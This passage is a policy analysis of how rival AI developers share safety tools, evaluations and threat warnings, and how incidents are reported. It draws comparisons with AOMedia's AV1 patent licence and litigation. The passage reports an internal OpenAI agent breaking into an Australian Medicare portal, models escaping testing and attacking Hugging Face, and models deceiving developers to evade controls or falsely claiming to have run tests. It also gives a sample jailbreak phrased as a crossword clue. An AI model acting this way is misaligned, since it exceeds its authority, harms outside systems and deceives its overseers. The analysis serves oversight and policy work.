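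The table sets out three of the agreements for which the evaluators or the companies have published detailed terms.

| Evaluator and host | Team and duration | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can remove material in agreed categories, and decides what falls in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | OpenAI can request removal of confidential material, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
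| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request removal of non-public material, and Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

Critics said OpenAI's version was much narrower than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards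 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the evaluators may publicly explain the limits of their work, so readers should at least learn what OpenAI withheld.

Companies are most anxious to protect information that could help their rivals, as METR's first big report from inside Anthropic shows. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the payoff test, this concern is A, the lost lead.

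A shared evaluator can therefore pass on lessons that rivals can't share directly. METR's staff can take what they learn about good testing from Anthropic to OpenAI while keeping each company's secrets, much as MITRE does with airlines' flight data. The weakness is that labs and evaluators negotiate each agreement separately. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Transluce plans to report its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers can at least compare the access each one had.

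The source of funding is a further difficulty, even when there is enough of it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, about twice what INPO spent on the whole American nuclear industry in 2010, without adjusting for inflation. But Anthropic will be paying a firm that evaluates it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. It aims to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December. Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and approves the staff.

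### What rivals did for a connection standard

AI developers can form a consortium quickly when a shared technology helps them sell products. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI model to connect to other software, such as a calendar or a company's customer records. Linking five AI assistants to 200 other services might require 1,000 separate connections without a standard, but only 205 adaptations with one, because each maker adapts its own product once.

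OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month. In December Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after software many companies share. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI and Block also contributed their own technology.

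MCP is AI's closest match to AV1. Like a codec, a connection standard gains value as more companies adopt it, and each company can see the benefit in its own sales. Single-vendor control mattered here too, because at first only Anthropic could change MCP. But MCP had spread widely before Anthropic gave it up, whereas VP9 had met resistance from the companies whose support Google most needed.

Anthropic gave away MCP and Petri within about five months of each other, and it compared the two donations itself when it handed over Petri. Both times it wanted a neutral home for the technology. Its largest rivals helped to found the body that took MCP, but a small non-profit took Petri. The payoff test explains this difference well, because OpenAI gains customers when its assistant can reach more services and gains few when it adopts a competitor's test for deception. Still, two cases can't settle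 the matter. MCP was also older and far better known, and a testing tool may need less joint management.

### Governments and single companies as suppliers

Apart from AILuminate, few of the main shared safety tools have come from consortia. A government paid for Inspect, and a single company paid for Petri. OpenAI and Anthropic arranged the cross-testing between themselves, and outside evaluators negotiate access with one company at a time.

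Petri fits Olson's account, in which one member of a group has enough at stake to fund a shared tool alone. Inspect does not, because the UK government, which built it, isn't a member of the group. The government can count most of the harm a tool spares its citizens as a benefit, so it can justify building one that no company would find worthwhile. It also has no competing model to favour.

The institute's release of Inspect makes AOMedia a weaker guide to the future of safety testing. AOMedia's seven founders needed one another because the existing standards bodies had not produced a free codec they trusted, but AI developers can already download a testing harness. In the hypothetical harness example, each company gained $10 million from the shared tool and lost $4 million through coordination, a reduced lead over rivals and exposure. If a government supplies a similar tool for free, a company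 can get most of the $10 million benefit without coordinating with rivals, so it has little reason to start a consortium. The absence of a consortium is therefore weak evidence that rivals are unwilling to cooperate, since they might have built a harness together if the institute had not released Inspect first.

Even with a free harness, testing still needs secret questions, neutral marking and inspectors with access to unreleased models. A government institute could also supply these, and SAFA may eventually take on some testing. If the UK government cut the institute's budget, the licence would keep the existing version of Inspect free, but someone would have to pay engineers to keep it working with new models. The AI developers would then face a decision closer to AOMedia's, though most of the code would already exist.

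## Deciding whether to share threat and incident information

Six rival AI developers already have a private channel for warning one another about dangers in their models. AOMedia offers little guidance on how well such a channel will work, because its members pooled designs and legal research and never had to admit product failures to one another. The payoff test gives a clearer forecast, which is that developers would probably share warnings about outside attackers fairly readily but keep quiet about their own failures. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on both points.

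### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three categories of information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak, or corrupt the data it learns from. Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, and a useful warning about one might identify the attackers or describe their methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

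The FMF's public accounts leave out most of the steps a warning goes through, but its rules give the outline. Suppose Anthropic finds that users can get past Claude's safeguards by writing a dangerous chemistry question as a crossword clue. Sharing is voluntary under the agreement, so Anthropic's staff decide whether to share the trick. If they do, other members receive the details in confidence, and their security teams can try the trick on their own models.

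The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the nine purposes for which those teams may use what they learn. They may improve their filters, write new evaluations or generate training examples that teach a model to resist the trick, but they may not use the warning to make their model better at chemistry. This limit protects the sender's lead, though it is probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read about a rival's new ability can't forget it when planning the next product.

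Setting up the channel took about a year of work with the members' lawyers and technical experts, which is a lot of coordination for a scheme that obliges nobody to contribute. In the meantime, the FMF ran some small trials. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the FMF helped notify researchers at other member companies.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had used the channel to exchange security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models and systems safer. The FMF had also drawn on the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions with both innocent and harmful uses. For example, a nurse and a terrorist might both ask how a disease spreads through a building. The FMF planned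 to try sharing with developers outside its membership next.

Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, described the channel to a US House subcommittee in June. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) put the FMF's spending on security research and evaluations at more than $10 million but gave no figures for the warnings its members had exchanged. The February update has none either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings members have sent, how quickly they sent them, or whether any member has used the channel to admit a serious failure of its own.

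Meserole urged Congress to judge such channels by the usefulness of the information rather than its volume. That is reasonable, since one jailbreak that works on every model matters more than a thousand that work only on an old version of one model. But the FMF could publish how many members contribute and the typical delay between discovery and warning without revealing secrets. Counting contributors was enough to expose free riding on the US government's exchange for cyber threat information.

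The FMF has an interest in describing its own channel as a success. But if its account is even roughly accurate, rivals share more than they would in Gordon and colleagues' model, where nobody shares anything without an extra incentive.

### Warnings about copied models

Members also seem to use the channel to protect their revenue. Through distillation, a developer can cheaply train a model on a better model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Companies often do this with their own models, but the leading American developers forbid customers from using distillation to build competing products.

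Toner (2026) described the most detailed public evidence of copying in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had used over 24,000 accounts. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so many of them might have looked like they belonged to ordinary busy customers.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect copying. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. The report is consistent with Meserole's testimony two months later, in which he described copying as a threat to security and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another about it.

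Pooling evidence is especially useful against this kind of copying. Chinese companies spread their requests over several American providers to avoid detection, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). If a copier sends 2,000 questions a day to each of three developers, each developer sees only a third of the operation. By comparing payment details or the timing of requests, they could recognise that a single customer was sending all 6,000.

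The payoff test predicts that companies will share this information. Each could lose sales to a cheaper copy, so it gets much of the benefit of stopping one. Warning the others gives away little of a company's lead, because the main competitor it harms is outside the group. The warning also reveals someone else's misconduct, which is far less embarrassing than revealing the company's own.

Meserole would object to treating copying as a purely commercial matter. A copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier releases it openly, criminals can use it without anyone monitoring them. That is a good reason to include copying in a safety agreement, but it makes the companies' motives harder to separate, since a warning about copying protects both the public and their profits.

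Revenue may not have been the members' original motive, since they signed their agreement a year before Bloomberg's report and the announcement emphasised weapons and cyberattacks. But the three American agencies date the copying to at least late 2024, so the members could already have had it in mind. A better test would compare how often, and how fast, members warn one another about copying and about biological misuse. If they were equally quick with both, the commercial motive would matter less than the payoff test suggests.

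Public announcements are a poor substitute for those figures. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the private reasoning its models use to work through a task. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July, so the public learned of the campaign about 12 weeks after it started, even though OpenAI was the victim. OpenAI may have told its rivals much sooner.

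### What companies must tell governments

The FMF distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, mutual exchange, usually before anything has gone badly wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body of an event that meets a set definition, normally because the law requires it. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage. In a block of flats, neighbours who warn one another about a faulty heater are sharing information, a landlord who notifies the council of a fire is reporting an incident, and the firefighters are responding to it.

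The FMF's channel is only for sharing, so the duty to report has to come from governments. In 2025, California passed SB 53, one of the first laws to impose this duty on frontier developers. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

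The definition is narrow. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the committee's analysis puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute does include one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The developer must report this only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

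The report can be short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Large developers must also summarise for the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and can submit these summaries confidentially.

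The EU's AI Act places a broader duty on providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk, which include the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance, sets deadlines for the initial report. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then files further reports as it learns more.

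Australia announced its plan on 10 November 2026. All frontier developers operating there would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, accept independent evaluation of their models and maintain security controls during development and after release, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government also agreed to consider requiring reports of "misaligned behavior", as a review had recommended, which could cover a model that acts against its instructions without hurting anyone. None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the government has not set the size of the penalties or a timetable for legislation.

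These laws change the payoff by very different amounts. In the hypothetical incident, a company with strong legal protection would still gain from reporting only if doing so avoided an expected penalty of more than $3 million. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Brookings notes, but the statute caps them at $1 million per violation. If an unreported incident had an even chance of being discovered, the expected fine at that cap would be $500,000, and the company would still lose $2.5 million by reporting.

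The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum would be $300 million. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that fine would cost it $15 million on average, enough to make reporting worthwhile without legal protection. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so this estimate overstates the pressure to report. But customers might punish a company more for concealing an incident than for having one, which would add to the pressure under both laws.

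### One escaped agent, traced through each route

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model hacked into an Australian portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. It retrieved both public and non-public files from the portal.

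Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. OpenAI explained how the agent had got in, offered a briefing and wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

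OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. The breach was public by 24 September, when *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported the government's anger. The government caused some of the delay, but most of it came before OpenAI sent the email.

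The table compares what other people learned with what each formal route would have told them, taking 12 August as the date of discovery.

| Route | Rival developers | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Unknown | An email to the affected agency on 10 September | News reports by 24 September |
| FMF channel | The agent's method, if OpenAI chose to share it | Nothing | Nothing |
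| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Probably nothing, because the breach injured nobody | Nothing |
| EU rules | Nothing directly | An initial report by 17 August, if the breach counted as serious and the rules covered the model | Nothing, unless officials published it |
| Australia's plan | Nothing directly | Rapid notice, with no deadline set yet | Not settled |

The EU entry is uncertain partly because the agent was internal. The Act's duties apply most clearly to models that a company has put on the European market, and lawyers could dispute whether they cover an unreleased prototype. If the breach had injured someone, Californian officials would have received a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, but that report would not have gone to the Australian agency with the insecure portal.

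Only the FMF's channel would have reached rivals directly. A direct warning matters because another company's agent might try the same thing. The agreement seems broad enough to cover such a warning, since its capabilities of concern include autonomous action and cyberattacks. But OpenAI had no obligation to send one, and there is no public record of whether it did.

California's SB 53 had a similar gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from testing. The governor had vetoed an earlier, stronger bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53. Wiener considers it a mistake that the narrower law left out the hack.

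OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its staff may have learned from the hack. The request also makes commercial sense, because a company whose failures are already public loses little from a stricter rule and gains if its competitors have to disclose theirs. Requiring every company to disclose reduces the lost lead in the payoff test, since no company has to disclose its failures alone.

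### Should sharing and reporting stay separate?

The FMF thinks so. It mainly argues that companies will tell one another less if joining the conversation can trigger a legal duty to report. An engineer who notices something odd might want to ask colleagues at other companies whether they have seen it too. If asking could start an investigation, the company's lawyers would tell the engineer to say nothing. Sharing would fall most for near misses, which companies can learn from before anyone gets hurt. American aviation deals with the same problem by protecting employees who report honest mistakes.

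The FMF also warns against vague definitions. If Australia's phrase "misaligned behavior" included every time a model claimed to have run a test it had skipped, a large developer might have to file thousands of reports a day, and officials could easily miss a report about a hacked hospital. Companies would also interpret the phrase differently, so a careful developer might look worse than a careless one because it reported more.

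The FMF's worry about deadlines is less convincing. It fears that short deadlines will force companies to explain an incident before they understand it. But California asks for only a few basic facts, and the European code lets a company send an initial report and add the analysis later. A company can truthfully report on the fifth day that its agent entered a government website and that nobody yet knows why.

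The argument against relying on voluntary sharing is that companies will leave out the failures they find most embarrassing. The Medicare breach supports this only in part. OpenAI told the agency about the breach, though apparently no law required it to, which counts against the idea that developers will always hide their mistakes. But it waited four weeks after documenting the breach, and then sent the report to an inbox meant for the general public. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, concluded that companies need outside scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

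Complete separation would also mean that if a member described a serious escape to the other five companies and no law required a report, its closest competitors would know about the danger while the government did not. Governments can prevent this without discouraging companies from using the FMF's channel. The duty to report should depend on the event, not on whether the company has discussed it. Breaking into an outsider's computers, for instance, could require a report even if it injured nobody. Regulators could also promise not to use what a company tells its rivals as evidence against it, while still penalising a company that failed to file its own report.

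A broader definition would close the most obvious gap in SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of the law, similarly concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The choice matters beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Even a perfect definition wouldn't have helped during the first 54 days of the Medicare case, between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had documented it. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that never searches its old records has nothing to report. OpenAI's review was voluntary and found an embarrassing failure, and a competitor that skipped such a review would have looked safer. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to monitor their agents, and to have someone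 outside the company check that they do. Australia's plan for independent evaluation could include this check if the evaluators may examine the records of internal agents as well as finished models.

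## Writing the licence and facing claims from firms it does not bind

AOMedia's founders could merge their codecs only if each knew what the others could do with its patents. They settled this in a licence of fewer than 1,000 words, checked for patents on the techniques that went into AV1, and set up a fund to help users who were taken to court. But a licence can't bind companies that never accepted it, and by 2026 some were suing businesses that used AV1. AI developers would need a similar agreement before sharing anything more sensitive than free testing software, though different outsiders, with different complaints, could disrupt it.

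### The licence, clause by clause

Under the Alliance for Open Media Patent License 1.0, every licensor lets every licensee make, use, sell, import and distribute AV1 encoders and decoders anywhere in the world, with no fee and no time limit. The grant covers only "necessary claims", meaning the parts of a patent that a product can't avoid infringing if it follows the AV1 specification, or that AOMedia's reference software infringes. Google's advertising patents are therefore excluded. The grant also covers necessary claims that a licensor acquires later, so it would include a patent Google buys in ten years if AV1 needs it. A licensor's successors are bound by the same promise.

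In return, a company that makes, sells or distributes an AV1 product must offer its own necessary claims on the same terms and include the licence text with the product. Somebody who only watches a film in AV1 doesn't have to offer anything. Eltzroth and Dini (2026), in *Universal Royalty-Free Reciprocity*, find three levels of obligation in this clause. A television maker that adds AV1 must license its patents free to the companies whose patents it uses, do the same for everyone else who makes AV1 products, and require all of them to make the same promise. The patent policy of the World Wide Web Consortium, which AOMedia took as its model, lets patent owners demand these terms, but AOMedia makes them compulsory.

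Each patent owner directly licenses the company that makes the product. A phone maker doesn't get its rights through its chip supplier, so it should keep them even if the supplier loses its own.

If a licensee or one of its affiliates sues, claiming that somebody's AV1 product infringes its necessary claims, every patent licence the licensee received under the agreement ends that day. There are exceptions for a company that is responding to such a suit or enforcing the licence.

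Suppose a company sells 50 million AV1 phones a year and thinks it could collect $20 million a year from rivals for its patents. If it sued them, it would have to negotiate with every other licensor. At a total of 80 cents a phone, it would owe $40 million a year, leaving it $20 million a year worse off. A company with the same patents but no AV1 products would collect the $20 million and owe nothing. The clause therefore deters manufacturers but has little effect on companies that make their money from licensing.

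Members can also withhold particular patents from the licence if they give notice in time. Eltzroth and Dini point out that this does little to help outsiders, who may not hear that AOMedia is working on something that uses their inventions.

Under the last clause, AOMedia's specification and software come "as is", and the licensors expressly refuse to guarantee that AV1 doesn't infringe anyone's patents.

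### From experiment to standard

The licence could not clear patents that members didn't own, so the engineers had to keep those patents out of the codec. They started from Google's code and added techniques from Cisco's Thor and Mozilla's Daala as experiments. One from Daala is called chroma from luma, meaning colour from brightness.

A codec stores the brightness and colour of a picture separately, but the two tend to change in the same places, such as the edge of a red ball on a grey table. A decoder that already has the brightness can use it to predict the colour. It estimates the average colour of a small block from the neighbouring blocks, and the encoder sends it a multiplier. If the average is 100, the multiplier is 0.5 and one pixel is 20 units brighter than the rest of the block, the decoder predicts that pixel's colour value as 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. The encoder then has to send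 only the difference between the prediction and the real value.

A technique like this entered AOMedia's shared code behind a flag, a switch that programmers set when they build the software. This one's flag was called "cfl". Engineers could encode the same videos with and without the technique and compare the results, and other members could check their work.

Specialist teams then looked at hardware and patents. The hardware reviewers checked whether the technique was practical to build into a chip, since a method that made files 1% smaller would not be worth using if it doubled the size of the decoder. Two separate parties also had to confirm independently that a feature did not infringe competing companies' patents. If the engineers could not find a way round a patent, AOMedia could invite its owner to join. Once a technique had enough support, the engineers turned it on by default. After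 it had passed every review, they deleted the flag and it became part of AV1.

This made expensive surprises less likely, but a judge can still disagree with two lawyers who read a patent the same way. AOMedia set up its legal defence fund for that risk. A small company facing a $500,000 demand would normally pay it, however weak the claim, if fighting it would cost $3 million in legal fees. The patent owner could then show that payment to the next company as evidence that the price was fair. The fund was meant to let smaller members and other AV1 users fight such claims instead.

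### Success makes AV1 worth suing over

AV1 is now common enough to make patent claims over it worth pursuing. Netflix reported in December 2025 that AV1 accounted for about 30% of its streaming. Even Access Advance (2026), which has a strong incentive to disparage a free codec, describes growing use by Google, Meta and Netflix and support in televisions, phones, browsers and chips.

The first organised demand came in 2019, when the patent licensing company Sisvel announced a pool for AV1. The Alliance for Open Media replied that its founders had wanted to leave behind this environment of high royalties and uncertain licences, and that it had settled the terms in advance. That was true of its members' patents, but it didn't answer the owners in Sisvel's pool, who had not agreed to those terms.

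Google had faced the same problem with VP8. After MPEG LA began organising a pool of VP8 patents, Google took a licence in 2013 that it could pass on to other users, as Eltzroth and Dini recount. There is no sign of a similar deal for AV1, and the number of claimants has grown. Access Advance's video distribution pool covers AV1, VP9, HEVC and its successor, VVC. Twelve more patent owners, including Sharp, joined the pool in the first half of 2026, according to Access Advance (2026). Amazon's position as a founder of AOMedia with a seat on its board has not protected it from outside claims. InterDigital, which earns its money from licensing, has sued the company over its Fire devices, as TechSpot's *Dolby sues Snap over video compression patent claims* notes.

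AOMedia announced AV1's successor, AV2, on 9 June 2026. Prototypes needed about 30% less data than AV1 for similar quality. Sisvel had announced plans for an AV2 patent pool six months earlier, before AOMedia had finished the specification. Eleven weeks after the release, Access Advance invited patent owners to discuss a pool for devices and software that use AV1 or AV2. It also expects to add AV2 to its video distribution pool in 2027.

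Eltzroth and Dini think AOMedia now puts less emphasis on its codecs being free. They count 14 uses of "royalty-free" in its 2018 announcement of AV1. The AV2 announcement (Alliance for Open Media, 2026) uses the term twice. The comparison is a little unfair, because the older announcement included comments from many members, and the new one does say that AOMedia developed AV2 under its royalty-free policy.

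### Dolby against Snap

Dolby sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in the United States and Brazil on 23 March 2026, making Snap the first streaming platform to face a lawsuit over AV1. General Electric (GE) originally applied for the four patents in the American case, and Dolby later bought GE's video patent business. Streaming Media suspected GE of organising the second HEVC pool in 2015.

The table lists the cases between the two companies.

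| Court | Date | Claim | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, federal court | 23 March | Dolby asserts four patents and seeks an injunction over AV1 | Dolby added five patents on 8 June |
| Rio de Janeiro, 1st Business Court | 23 March | Dolby asserts two AV1 patents | On 15 April the judge gave Snap five days to justify its use of them |
| Rio de Janeiro, 3rd Business Court | 23 March | Dolby asserts two HEVC patents | Dolby filed a further HEVC case there on 8 June |
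| London, High Court | July | Snap sues Dolby and Access Advance | Snap filed its claim |

Accounts of the Delaware case differ on which patents concern AV1. In March, the patent news site ip fray (2026) reported that Dolby wanted an AV1 injunction over one of the four patents. That patent covers entropy coding, which gives common values shorter codes, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. In June, ip fray's *Dolby doubles down on Snap* (2026) described all four as HEVC patents. Both descriptions can be right, because the two codecs use similar techniques and one patent can cover both.

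Dolby's complaint in the American case clearly covers AV1. According to a passage in Streaming Learning Center's *When There's No FRAND*, Dolby asks the court to stop Snap from decoding AV1 video and encoding video into AV1. The passage doesn't show whether Dolby also asserts the other three patents against AV1, as TechSpot's summary suggests it does.

Snap may be in a weaker position than if it had used only a codec with FRAND terms. A patent owner that has promised to license on fair terms has accepted that money is adequate compensation, so American courts seldom let it block a product. Dolby made no such promise for AV1. The damages could be higher too. In *Optis v. Huawei*, a jury awarded $7.7 million for one video patent without a FRAND promise, 11 times the average for four patents with one ($2.8 million in total). Jan Ozer concedes in Streaming Learning Center that the first patent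 may just have been more valuable.

Dolby can't charge whatever it likes, though, because courts ask what a willing buyer would have paid, and Snap could have used H.264, HEVC or VP9 instead. But Dolby is also asking for up to triple damages, arguing that Snap must have known about the patents because it had taken a licence from Access Advance's HEVC pool.

There seems to be no public report of a decision on the AV1 injunction in Rio. In May, a different judge in the city granted Dolby a preliminary injunction against the television maker Skyworth, according to ip fray's *Rio court grants Dolby preliminary injunction in AV1 patent dispute against Skyworth* (2026). Skyworth must stop using the technology in products it sells in Brazil or pay about $6,000 a day, up to about $120,000. The ruling relies on technical reports that Dolby supplied with its complaint, and the court has ordered its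 own accelerated examination.

Snap may have sued in London to have a court set the price of a licence. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) reports that the UK Supreme Court has confirmed that companies can challenge patent pools' rates before taking a licence. A federal court in Massachusetts had refused to set a worldwide rate when the streaming company Roku asked for one, so London was a sensible choice. The patent newsletter writer michael7924 (2026), in *VDP Pool Faces First Challenge as Snap Sues Dolby, Access Advance*, wondered whether Snap would ask for a rate for AV1 alone or for the whole pool. A rate for the whole pool looks easier to get, because Dolby has made FRAND promises about HEVC that a court can enforce.

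Snap is a member of AOMedia, so this would be an obvious time to use the defence fund. Ozer calls the fund "now-disappeared" and thinks AOMedia must either back its members or stop calling AV1 free. He plainly dislikes AOMedia's publicity and works in marketing for a company that sells video encoders, but AOMedia doesn't appear to have announced any help for Snap. Snap, worth about $7.5 billion in March, may also be too big to qualify.

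Two other members, both on AOMedia's board, have chosen to pay for licences from the video distribution pool. Meta took one in July, according to Telecompaper's *Meta takes up licence for Access Advance VDP patent pool*, and Tencent is both a licensee and one of the patent owners the pool pays. Neither fact proves that AV1 needs a paid licence, because the pool also covers HEVC and VVC, which nobody promised would be free. But a company that wants Access Advance's patents for those codecs now gets AV1 coverage in the same licence, so it is less likely to fight over AV1 separately.

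### What "royalty-free" can and cannot promise

Dolby, one of the patent owners, says it never accepted AOMedia's licence and doesn't intend to be bound by it. Access Advance (2026) adds that Dolby made no promise of any kind about AV1, whether to license it free or on FRAND terms. Access Advance's chief executive, Peter Moller, argues that calling a codec royalty-free doesn't remove the patents underneath it. In June, Dolby repeated that neither it nor Access Advance owed anyone FRAND terms for AV1, according to *Dolby ratchets up the pressure on Snap* (Ritti, 2026).

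AOMedia's best answer to such claims is the reciprocity clause, which makes any company that distributes AV1 products a licensor, even if it never signs anything. Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips play AV1, but Qualcomm has declared that it doesn't accept the licence. If Qualcomm is right that the licence doesn't bind it, it also has no free licence to the patents of Google, Apple or Samsung, and any of them could in theory demand a royalty on its chips. There is little case law on licences of this kind, so it is hard to say which side would win. AOMedia can't use this argument against a patent owner that sells no AV1 products.

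AOMedia made some concession in May 2023, on the day the European Commission closed an inquiry into the licence, by stating that members and licensees were also free to offer and negotiate "different FRAND terms". Eltzroth and Dini read this as a step away from free licensing. Dini founded Sisvel, which has an obvious interest in that reading, and AOMedia insisted that its policy had not changed. The word "also" supports AOMedia, because it means a member may offer a paid licence alongside the free one, and a customer who can have the free one has little reason to choose the paid one.

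Eltzroth and Dini have a better point about fairness. Suppose a research company's patents would earn five cents on each of 200 million AV1 devices a year. Accepting the licence would cost it $10 million a year, while a manufacturer with no patents would give up nothing and save money on every device. The same contract suits the manufacturer much better. That is a good reason for the research company to stay out, but not for the manufacturers to stop making the offer.

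"Royalty-free" accurately describes AOMedia's own licence, but it is misleading about what AV1 will cost. AOMedia removed many of the largest possible claimants, and its codec still looks cheap beside the 27.7 cents to $1.68 per device that Access Advance asks for VVC. Microsoft's spokesman wanted certainty about cost in 2015, but a company adopting AV1 in 2026 has to deal with two pool administrators, several independent patent owners and courts on three continents. This is uncomfortably close to the situation companies faced with HEVC in the summer AOMedia began.

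### Terms for sharing safety work

Patents are a much smaller threat to shared safety work than to video coding, because a test harness doesn't have to follow a fixed specification as a decoder does. If somebody claimed a patent on one way of scoring answers, engineers could usually score them another way. Developers could still copy AOMedia's practice, described on its *License* page, of releasing software under both a copyright licence and its patent licence. The MIT licence that covers Inspect and Petri has no express patent clause, but a short patent promise from each contributor would remove any doubt.

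Warnings, secret test questions and incident reports need a fuller agreement. A workable draft might contain these terms:

1. **Contribution.** Each member tells the others about any flaw in its own safeguards that could affect their models, within five days of confirming it. Only members that do this receive the others' reports.
2. **Use.** Members may use a report to test, repair and monitor their models. They may not use it to make a model more capable or to advertise against the sender.
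3. **Confidentiality.** Each member names the employees who may read reports, keeps product teams out, and deletes the details after 12 months. Nothing prevents a member from telling a government what the law requires.
4. **Liability.** Senders don't guarantee that a report is complete. Members give up claims against one another over honest mistakes, though not over deliberate deception.
5. **Loss of access.** A member that breaks the rules on use or confidentiality loses test content and detailed reports for a year. It still receives urgent warnings about attacks in progress.

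The first term is modelled on AOMedia's reciprocity, but it is harder to enforce. Anyone can look up a member's patents because patent offices publish them, but no register lists the failures a company hasn't reported. A developer could stop looking for flaws without breaking any rule and still receive everyone else's warnings. So, like a reporting law, the agreement would have to require members to search for flaws and let an outsider check that they do.

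In a safety agreement, the rules on use and confidentiality serve the purpose that patents serve in AOMedia's licence. AOMedia can publish the whole AV1 specification because its members still own the inventions in it and can sue a company that breaks the terms. Trade secrets, however, lose their protection once they become public. If OpenAI explained to Anthropic how a jailbreak got past one of its filters, it might have to reveal how the filter worked, and no court could make competitors forget that after a leak. The agreement therefore has to limit who can read which information.

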